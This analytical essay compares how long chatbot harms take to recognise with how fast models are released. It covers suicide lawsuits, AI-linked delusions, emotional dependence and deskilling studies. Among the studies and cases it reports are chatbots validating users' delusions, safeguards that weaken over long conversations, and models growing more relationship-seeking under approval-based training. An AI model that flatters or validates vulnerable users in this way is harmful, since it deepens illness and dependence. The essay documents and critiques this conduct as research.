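The GPT-4 dates come from endoflife.date, and the planned API shutdown dates come from OpenAI. The Claude dates match Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the dates for the two Gemini models come from Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

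A model is usually the newest of its line for only a small part of its time in service. Claude Opus 4.1 was the newest Opus for 16 weeks but stayed in service for a year. GPT-5.1 succeeded GPT-5 after 14 weeks, but GPT-5 is due to stay available through the API for 16 months in total.

GPT-4o shows how much the rate of replacement depends on where people use a model. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had already withdrawn the model once, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it after some paying users objected. ChatGPT ran a series of different versions under the same name, while API customers could choose a fixed version. The version dated 6 August 2024 will have been in service for 29 months when OpenAI shuts it down, so someone using an app built on it could talk to exactly the same model for more than two years.

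Retirement policies set minimum notice periods, which make it likely that old models will overlap with new ones. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice and does not plan to retire its recent models until at least a year after their release. Amazon and Google offer Claude on their own platforms and can set their own retirement schedules for it. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them and promised to keep serving the models until further notice. It had earlier listed October as the earliest retirement date for several of them.

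When a model stays in service for a long time, researchers can study the same version while people use it. But if a harm takes two years to recognise, the developer may have turned the model off after one. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights, so it could in principle make an old model available again.

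### More people exposed during the same lag

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, about 500 million in April 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. A lag of the same length therefore exposed about twelve times as many people in 2026 as in 2023.

Suppose a flaw harms one in every 100,000 weekly users each month, a rate invented for illustration. Over a 12-month lag, it would harm 12,000 people if the product had 100 million users, and 144,000 if it had 1.2 billion. This calculation assumes that the number of users stays constant during the lag, but in reality it has been growing. If a harm that ChatGPT began causing in April 2025 had been discovered in September 2026, the number of users would have more than doubled in between.

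The number of weekly users is an imperfect measure of exposure. It counts people who ask one question a week the same as people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every day, and a harm that requires heavy use might affect only a small minority. It also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, and users of Claude and Gemini. Still, even if the detection lag had halved since 2023, the number of people exposed would have risen.

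### The interval to compare with detection lags

For late 2026, a reasonable range for the time between a developer's model releases is 3 to 11 weeks. The lower end is the time until the developer releases any new general-purpose model, and the upper end is the time until it replaces its most capable one. Epoch's seven weeks is a convenient middle value. A version's service life, meaning how long people can go on using it, has been between one and three years for most established models.

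In the earlier example, the developer released a model every two months and took 26 months to correct a harm, which resulted in 13 flawed models. Releases every 11 weeks would have produced 11 flawed models, every seven weeks 17, and every three weeks 38.

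## How long did it take to recognise harms from chatbots?

Three harms linked to chatbots have a long enough history for a timeline: suicide and self-harm, delusions that grow during long conversations, and emotional dependence. For each, the developer's first substantial fix came about three years after the product launched, while the largest developers now release new models every 3 to 11 weeks. Researchers and courts have not settled how far chatbots cause these harms, so most of the dates show when somebody alleged a harm or acted on it.

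### Suicide and self-harm

Character.AI, a companion app on which people talk to invented characters, opened to the public in September 2022. Legal Newsline reports that Sewell Setzer, a boy from Orlando, Florida, downloaded it in April 2023. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, aged 14, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October. AI CERTs gives both dates in its timeline and reports that Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s on 25 November 2025.

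If Garcia's account is right, latency was about 10 months, recognition took another 8, and the fix took 13 more, for a total of 31 months. The 8 months are uncertain, because the family or the company may have made the connection well before the lawsuit. The 13 months are much longer than the 2 assumed in the earlier example. Character.AI made smaller changes in the meantime. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a hostile survey of reported harms, notes that the company promised new protections for minors, suicide-prevention pop-ups and a larger safety team, but that harmful characters remained on the site. The later fix removed the app's main feature for a whole group of customers, which a company has obvious commercial reasons to delay.

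Setzer's use of the app and his death are facts, but Garcia's claim that a chatbot pushed him to kill himself is still an allegation because no trial tested the evidence. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the main claims, which meant only that they could go ahead. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued because of its ties to Character.AI, agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. According to the Associated Press (2026), the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court documents did not disclose.

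The best-known case involving ChatGPT developed faster. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with it, and his parents sued OpenAI. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the company responded on 26 August, after the New York Times had covered the lawsuit. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI thereby acknowledged that people in crisis were using ChatGPT, but not that it had made things worse.

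THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that OpenAI conceded that its safeguards, which worked in short conversations, could become less reliable in long ones. This fault matters whatever happened in the Raine case, because a test made up of short exchanges would miss it.

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week after the company's first statement, promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The improved version is dated 3 October, less than six weeks after the August statement and about six months after Adam Raine's death. According to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*, a court has since brought together a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in one proceeding in California.

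OpenAI also had a rival's experience to learn from. Garcia's lawsuit had been public for ten months when OpenAI made its August statement, and OpenAI had released five models in that time. The company already trained its models to direct suicidal users to crisis lines. But the Setzer case involved months of conversation with one chatbot, and OpenAI later admitted that its safeguards weakened in that situation.

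### Delusions in long conversations

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About nine months later, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial warning that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to them. He had tried the chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they were risky, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. There were no verified cases at the time, and PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* reports that he used hypothetical examples instead, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot.

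Real cases took two more years to reach the psychiatric journals. Østergaard's second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025), was accepted on 26 July 2025. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, was one of the first clinical reports. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep. During another sleepless night, she came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". A psychiatric hospital admitted her a few hours later.

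One woman's symptoms appeared soon after she started using a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who became convinced over three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. If harms often appear this quickly, most of the delay before researchers began counting cases came from slowness to recognise harms that had already occurred.

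Hospital records support this. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. A keyword search and a manual check identified 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. The raters judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Clinicians recorded 24 of these cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They had recorded the other 4 before then, at least 14 months before Østergaard's second editorial. As with the break-ins by AI agents, the evidence was in records that nobody had searched, although a doctor with one such patient could hardly have seen a pattern.

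The Vanderbilt study appeared in October 2026. In November 2025, Østergaard's group had already posted the results of a similar search in Denmark. They searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful, including 11 with delusions. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to relieve loneliness. Mentions of harm became more frequent over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. In Aarhus University's *New research* he calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only cases that somebody had written down.

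Published research remained thin even after these searches began. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users.

### Emotional dependence and OpenAI's estimates

The start of emotional dependence is harder to date than that of the other two harms, because no death or hospital admission marks it. Garcia's lawsuit had already alleged that her son became addicted to his conversations. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance by April 2025, but took its first public measures on 4 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* reports that, after months of reports of users with delusions and dependency, the company added reminders to take breaks during long chats and improved how ChatGPT detects distress.

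According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company looked at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and did not judge success by time spent or clicks. But people who depend on a chatbot also come back every day, so return visits cannot be used to tell them apart from satisfied customers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's initial estimates of how common the warning signs were.

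| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in unsatisfactory responses after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asking outside experts to review its definitions, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matching conversations. The company warned that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improved. Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the shares would count them more than once.

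False positives are a particular problem when signs are this rare. Suppose that 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds about 300 more, so the estimate is 0.07% when the true figure is 0.05%. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

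Among the roughly 500 million weekly users of April 2025, 0.07% is 350,000 people and 0.15% is 750,000. These figures count people whose messages showed certain signs in one week. OpenAI did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, and many would have been ill or suicidal without it. Bergson and colleagues still cited the October 2025 shares a year later, which suggests that OpenAI had not published newer ones.

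In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It had released GPT-5 in August without these additions. On a new set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time and the October version 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the August model did much better than 27% in ordinary use.

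Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the October model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All these figures describe the model's responses, not whether users became less ill or less dependent. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes for cases where the risk emerges gradually.

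### The lags compared

The next table collects the dates. "By" before a date means there may have been earlier warnings or cases. The release counts use the same definition as the earlier table of model releases, which did not include Character.AI.

| | Suicide (Character.AI) | Suicide (ChatGPT) | Delusions (ChatGPT) | Emotional dependence (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Sep 2022 | 30 Nov 2022 | 30 Nov 2022 | 30 Nov 2022 |
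| Published warning | By 22 Oct 2024 | By 22 Oct 2024 (Garcia's lawsuit) | Aug 2023 | By 22 Oct 2024 (Garcia's lawsuit) |
| Public case involving the product | By 22 Oct 2024 | By 26 Aug 2025 | By 26 Jul 2025 | By 4 Aug 2025 |
| Estimate of how common it is | – | 27 Oct 2025 | 27 Oct 2025 | 27 Oct 2025 |
| Developer's acknowledgement | By Aug 2025 | 26 Aug 2025 | 4 Aug 2025 | 4 Aug 2025 |
| First substantial fix | 25 Nov 2025 | 3 Oct 2025 | 3 Oct 2025 | 3 Oct 2025 |
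| Launch to public case | 25 months | 33 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| Launch to fix | 38 months | 34 months | 34 months | 34 months |
| Warning to fix | 13 months | 11 months | 26 months | 11 months |
| Developer's releases, launch to fix | – | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Developer's releases, warning to fix | – | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Some of these dates depend on judgement. The table dates the fix to October 2025, when OpenAI retrained the model for all three harms and measured the result. OpenAI had already removed one cause in April by withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, and had made a partial fix in August. Psychiatric Times dates the company's first admission that ChatGPT had caused mental-health problems to July. Using these earlier dates would shorten the lags by a few weeks or months.

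The choice of starting point makes a bigger difference. ChatGPT in late 2022 was weaker, had fewer users and could not remember earlier conversations. If the delusions became a serious problem only with GPT-4o, the count should start in May 2024, and OpenAI took just under 17 months to reach its October fix, releasing seven more models in that time. The Vanderbilt cases from before May 2024 suggest that the problem did not begin with GPT-4o, but there are only four of them.

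The three ChatGPT columns are also far from independent. OpenAI fixed all three problems in one update, during a few months when lawsuits and press reports drew attention to all of them. The columns are closer to one observation than three, so they can't be used to estimate a typical lag.

OpenAI released the retrained model only about two months after it acknowledged the problems. For delusions, that acknowledgement came 24 months after the warning, so the total time from warning to fix was 26 months.

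### Do chatbots cause delusions or accompany them?

People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. *AI in Psychotherapy* mentions patients who believed that radios were listening to them, satellites were spying on them or implanted chips were tracking them, and notes that some had never used the technology they feared. A person who becomes psychotic today may have delusions about ChatGPT because it is familiar. At Vanderbilt, 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no documented chatbot use. Chatbot use seemed to have made another 28 patients worse.

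Many cases would also occur by chance. Suppose 20 per 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 500 million ChatGPT users, that would be 100,000 people a year. Many of them would have talked to the chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. Even a large number of such reports therefore cannot show that the chatbot was responsible.

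Heavy chatbot use might be an early symptom. Somebody entering a manic episode sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then worsens their condition.

The patient described by Pierre and colleagues was taking a prescription stimulant and had barely slept before her first episode. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs, then relapsed three months later, after she had stopped taking them, gone back to the stimulant and lost sleep on a journey. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o. Chatbot use, the stimulant and lack of sleep preceded both episodes, so it is unclear from this case which mattered most.

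There is still good reason to think that chatbots contribute. Unlike the radios and satellites that people have delusions about, a chatbot can agree with the person and supply new details. In the patient's chat log, the chatbot does both. Østergaard says he is "quite certain" that the relationship is causal, but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until somebody tests it.

The Vanderbilt study suggests that chatbots mostly worsen an illness that is beginning or already present. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were having a first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of patients whose notes mentioned only neutral uses of AI. But 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3. Worsening an illness is still a harm, and people may most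 need somebody to disagree with them during an early episode. However, the raters worked from clinicians' notes without chat logs, and their categories are not clinically validated.

Two other findings from the study are weaker than they look. Bergson and colleagues found that 86% of the cases fall in the months after GPT-4o's release. This is unsurprising, because those months make up 57% of the period they searched, and during them ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users and doctors began to hear about AI psychosis. The researchers say that their design cannot establish causation. They also write that their prevalence of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but they measured the share of a hospital system's mental-health patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked chatbot use to worse psychosis, while OpenAI measured the share of all users who showed possible signs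 of psychosis or mania in a single week.

Researchers could learn more by comparing what patients wrote to a chatbot with the course of their illness. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will make this comparison using patients' chat logs, mental-health histories and treatment records.

Strictly speaking, the detection lag for delusions has not ended. Whether chatbots cause them was still an open question when the Vanderbilt study appeared in October 2026, 46 months after ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI had released 20 models by then. The company had acted a year before the study, on evidence far short of proof.

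### Harms that nobody has recognised yet

A table of recognised harms leaves out those that nobody has recognised yet. ChatGPT turns four in November 2026, so its timeline cannot yet include a harm that takes more than four years to recognise. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes the average time to recognition in the table too short.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose that a product harms a group of people who all started using it at launch, and that the time until somebody recognises each case follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* years. This means that an unrecognised case is equally likely to be recognised in any given month, however long it has already gone unnoticed. After *t* years, the share of cases recognised is

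1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

With a mean of 5 years and a product that is 4 years old, this is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. The mean lag of the recognised cases is

*m* − *t* · e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)),

which comes to 5 − 4 × 0.449 / 0.551, or about 1.7 years. Somebody who studied every recognised case would conclude that harms come to light in under two years, when the true average is five. The other 45% of cases would not be in the study at all.

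A longer true lag would hardly change what the researcher sees:

| True mean lag | Cases recognised after 4 years | Mean lag of recognised cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 0.9 years |
| 5 years | 55% | 1.7 years |
| 50 years | 8% | 2.0 years |

Between the last two rows, the true mean delay increases tenfold, but the observed mean rises by only about three months. The longer delay mainly increases the share of cases that are still hidden, and nobody can count those.

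New users make the problem worse, because harms to them have had less time to come to light. If people start using the product at a steady rate over the four years, instead of all at launch, and the true mean lag is again 5 years, only 31% of cases have come to light by the end, with a mean lag of about 1.2 years. ChatGPT's user numbers have grown quickly, so recent users make up an even larger share than in this calculation.

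The same applies to kinds of harm as well as individual cases. Suicide and psychosis lead to deaths, hospital admissions and lawsuits, which produce dated records and attract reporters. Emotional dependence is less visible, and people noticed it partly because of the other two. A gradual loss of skill or judgement among people who rely on chatbots at work would produce no such records. The timelines for suicide, delusions and dependence therefore cover the harms that were easiest to notice, and cannot show whether slower ones exist.

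## Which harms do tests before each release miss?

A developer that tests each model for a few weeks before release can find faults that appear quickly, but it will miss harms that begin only after months of use. It can also overlook a slow decline across releases if it compares each model only with the previous one. Researchers have followed users of chatbots and other AI tools for periods ranging from a single session to 30 months, and some effects appeared only in the longer studies. It is also hardest to establish what caused the effects in those studies.

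### Acute incidents and cumulative exposure

An acute incident is a harm that follows one output or action closely enough that people can connect the two. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were acute because a single transcript contained both the mistake and its consequence. A cumulative-exposure harm comes from repeated use over weeks or years, and no single output causes it.

An older example comes from social media. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* reports that a coroner ruled in 2022 that this material had contributed to her death, and that the platforms' algorithms had pushed harmful posts she had not asked for. Each recommendation could look harmless alone.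 Similarly, a safety check that examines one chatbot reply at a time can miss harm that builds over a long series, because every reply can stay below the threshold for concern.

Tests before release can also miss harms that develop over months of use. Testers can simulate a conversation of several hundred messages in an afternoon, and may find that a model's safeguards weaken towards the end, as OpenAI admitted in 2025. But some of the harm may lie in how a person changes after talking to the model every evening for months, for example in whom she turns to for help, and testers cannot simulate that.

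OpenAI's newer checks, which cover emotional reliance and an agent's conduct over a whole task, examine only what the model does. A model can pass the emotional reliance test by responding well to someone who already seems dependent, but the score does not show how many users will become dependent over the following year.

### A test that ends too early

Suppose that a harm affects one user in 10,000 each month, starting on the first day. A four-week trial with 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one victim. With 30,000 people the chance rises to 95%, so a developer can solve this problem by running a bigger trial. But if the same risk begins only after six months of use, a four-week trial ends too early to detect it, even with a million people.

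A harm that grows steadily from the start is detectable in principle, but a short test needs far more participants to detect it. If a chatbot steadily lowers its users' wellbeing by 0.26 standard deviations over a year (a standard deviation measures how far people typically differ from the average), the loss after four weeks is only 0.02. Researchers would need about 230 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the full year's loss at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 39,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the four-week loss.

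Longer trials fit badly with current release intervals. If a developer replaces its flagship model every 11 weeks, a six-month trial that begins on release day will end after two successors have come out. If the trial has to finish before the model's release, it will delay that release by half a year.

Researchers outside the companies have also mostly run short trials. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which describes a three-week experiment with the chatbot Replika, reports that earlier trials of this kind lasted three to five weeks.

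### Small losses that add up

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also miss small declines that add up over several releases. Statisticians call the same problem biocreep when it occurs in non-inferiority trials, where a company has to show only that its new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. If each company compares its drug with the last one approved, the drugs can become slightly less effective with every approval, even though each one passed its trial.

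If each AI model causes some harm 1% more often than the model before it, then after *n* releases the harm has become more frequent by

1.01^*n* − 1,

which is about 13% after 12 releases. A developer that releases a model every seven weeks would get there in about 19 months.

This can happen without the developer deciding to accept it, because a single comparison will rarely reveal a 1% relative change. Suppose that 10% of test conversations go badly with the first model and 10.1% with the second. The developer would need about 1.4 million test conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the decline continues at the same rate, 11.3% of conversations go badly with the twelfth successor, and about 9,300 conversations with each model are enough to distinguish it from the first. A developer that keeps an old model as a fixed reference can therefore detect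 the drift with about 1/150 as many conversations.

Biocreep requires something that keeps pushing successive releases in the same direction. If each release were equally likely to be 1% better or 1% worse, the typical net change after 12 releases would be only about 3.5%, in either direction. Training on users' approval might provide a consistent push, since it rewards whatever people like in the moment.

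There is some evidence of such a push. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for "relationship-seeking" behaviour in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. This behaviour includes simulating emotion, claiming personal experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale, or about 0.13 points in seven weeks, which a developer comparing one model with the next would probably ignore. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores, and the trend covers the 100 models together rather than one developer's successive releases. The scores also measure only a style of behaviour, and the researchers had to study its effects on people separately.

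### Four weeks with a chatbot

To study those effects, Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a model with publicly available weights. They did this by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote, which let them set its warmth precisely, from cold and formal to acting very eager for a relationship. In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

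In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder about conversations ending, and did so faster if they talked to the warm versions. Those who talked to the warm versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The researchers describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", which psychologists also observe in addiction. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

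A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. It also had no detectable effect on their belief that AI systems are conscious, which rose by about 5 points after a month of regular use. A developer that tested only first conversations would have missed both effects and concluded that people preferred the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing.

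The comparison between one session and a month is less reliable than the one between warm and cold, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. They found no measurable effect of warmth on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. The trial shows that attachment can grow within a month, but does not establish whether it eventually harms people.

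OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of ChatGPT itself, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

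People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not set how long people talked, so people having a bad month may have talked to it more. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot.

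The study also came late for guiding release decisions. Fang and colleagues published their results ten months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models, including GPT-4.5.

Other studies lasting days or weeks found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily chat, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' wellbeing. It also cites an experiment in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that among 291 older adults living alone, frequent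 users of an AI smart speaker had become less lonely two months later.

These results count against the simple claim that chatbots make people lonely. They don't rule out later harm, because someone can feel better after every chat and still see friends less often by the end of the year.

### A year or more

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those who were more engaged at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. The associations were weak. The follow-up survey measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first.

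The study illustrates two problems a developer would face in any year-long test. Almost 63% of the participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Heavier users were less likely to return, although they are the people such a study most needs. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing people. The researchers also did not know how Character.AI had changed its models during the year. A study this long measures the effect of a changing service, and its results may not apply to any particular version.

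*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 2026 paper by Folk and Dunn, covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. The researchers found no significant effect of chatbot use on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, although people who felt less connected turned to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. The case for long-term harm is still weak if the result depends on the measure used.

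Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied people with a long history of AI use, without waiting years, by taking AI away from 625 regular ChatGPT users. Most of them used it mainly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group met others in person more often. The longer block had no significant effect on mood or wider wellbeing.

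Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither difference had been significant when the block ended, so a study that stopped then would have missed both.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, while their daily time on it made no difference. This would fit an effect that builds up over months or years, but early adopters may also differ from newer users in other ways. Participants knew which group they were in, and everyone had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people who depend on it most. Zhao and colleagues also measured the effect of removing AI in general, so a developer cannot use their result to judge whether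 its next model is safe to release.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, concludes that studies have documented dependency and the displacement of human contact in some groups of users, but have not yet measured either as a causal effect across a population.

### Skills that people stop using

When a company tests an AI tool, it usually measures how well people work with the tool. If people lose skill, the loss shows only when they work without the tool.

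The most discussed example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible growths during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they looked only at examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

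The study has serious weaknesses. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics pointed out that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

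Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied the same question in Norway between 2021 and 2025, with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
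|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group, and no lasting gain once they adjusted for differences between patients. Their study has the better design, because they planned the comparison in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

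Experiments on learning have produced mixed results too. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary-school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse afterwards on their own, although a version set up to guide them like a tutor partly prevented this. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports arithmetic and reading experiments with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI and then lost it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

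Other studies found no loss of skill, or even a gain. In a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, cited in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people performed better with AI but afterwards showed neither a loss of skill nor extra learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and still had a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who let it write for them.

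How people use AI therefore seems to matter a great deal, and it can change over time. A student may ask for explanations at first and for finished essays later, after a short experiment has ended.

The longest study of pupils suggests that the full loss in exam scores takes about two years to appear. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils for 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their homework time fell by 30%. Their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in the high-school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam. A developer that released a model every seven weeks would release about 15 models in two years.

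AI would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only homework. A six-month study that included exams would have found a problem, so some of the harm appeared within that time. But these figures come from a comparison without random assignment. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that pupils described their own AI use and started at different times, so the researchers compared changes in scores between those who had started and those who had not. This assumes that both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI. Pupils who were losing interest in school may have been quicker to let AI do their homework, and their exam results would have fallen anyway.

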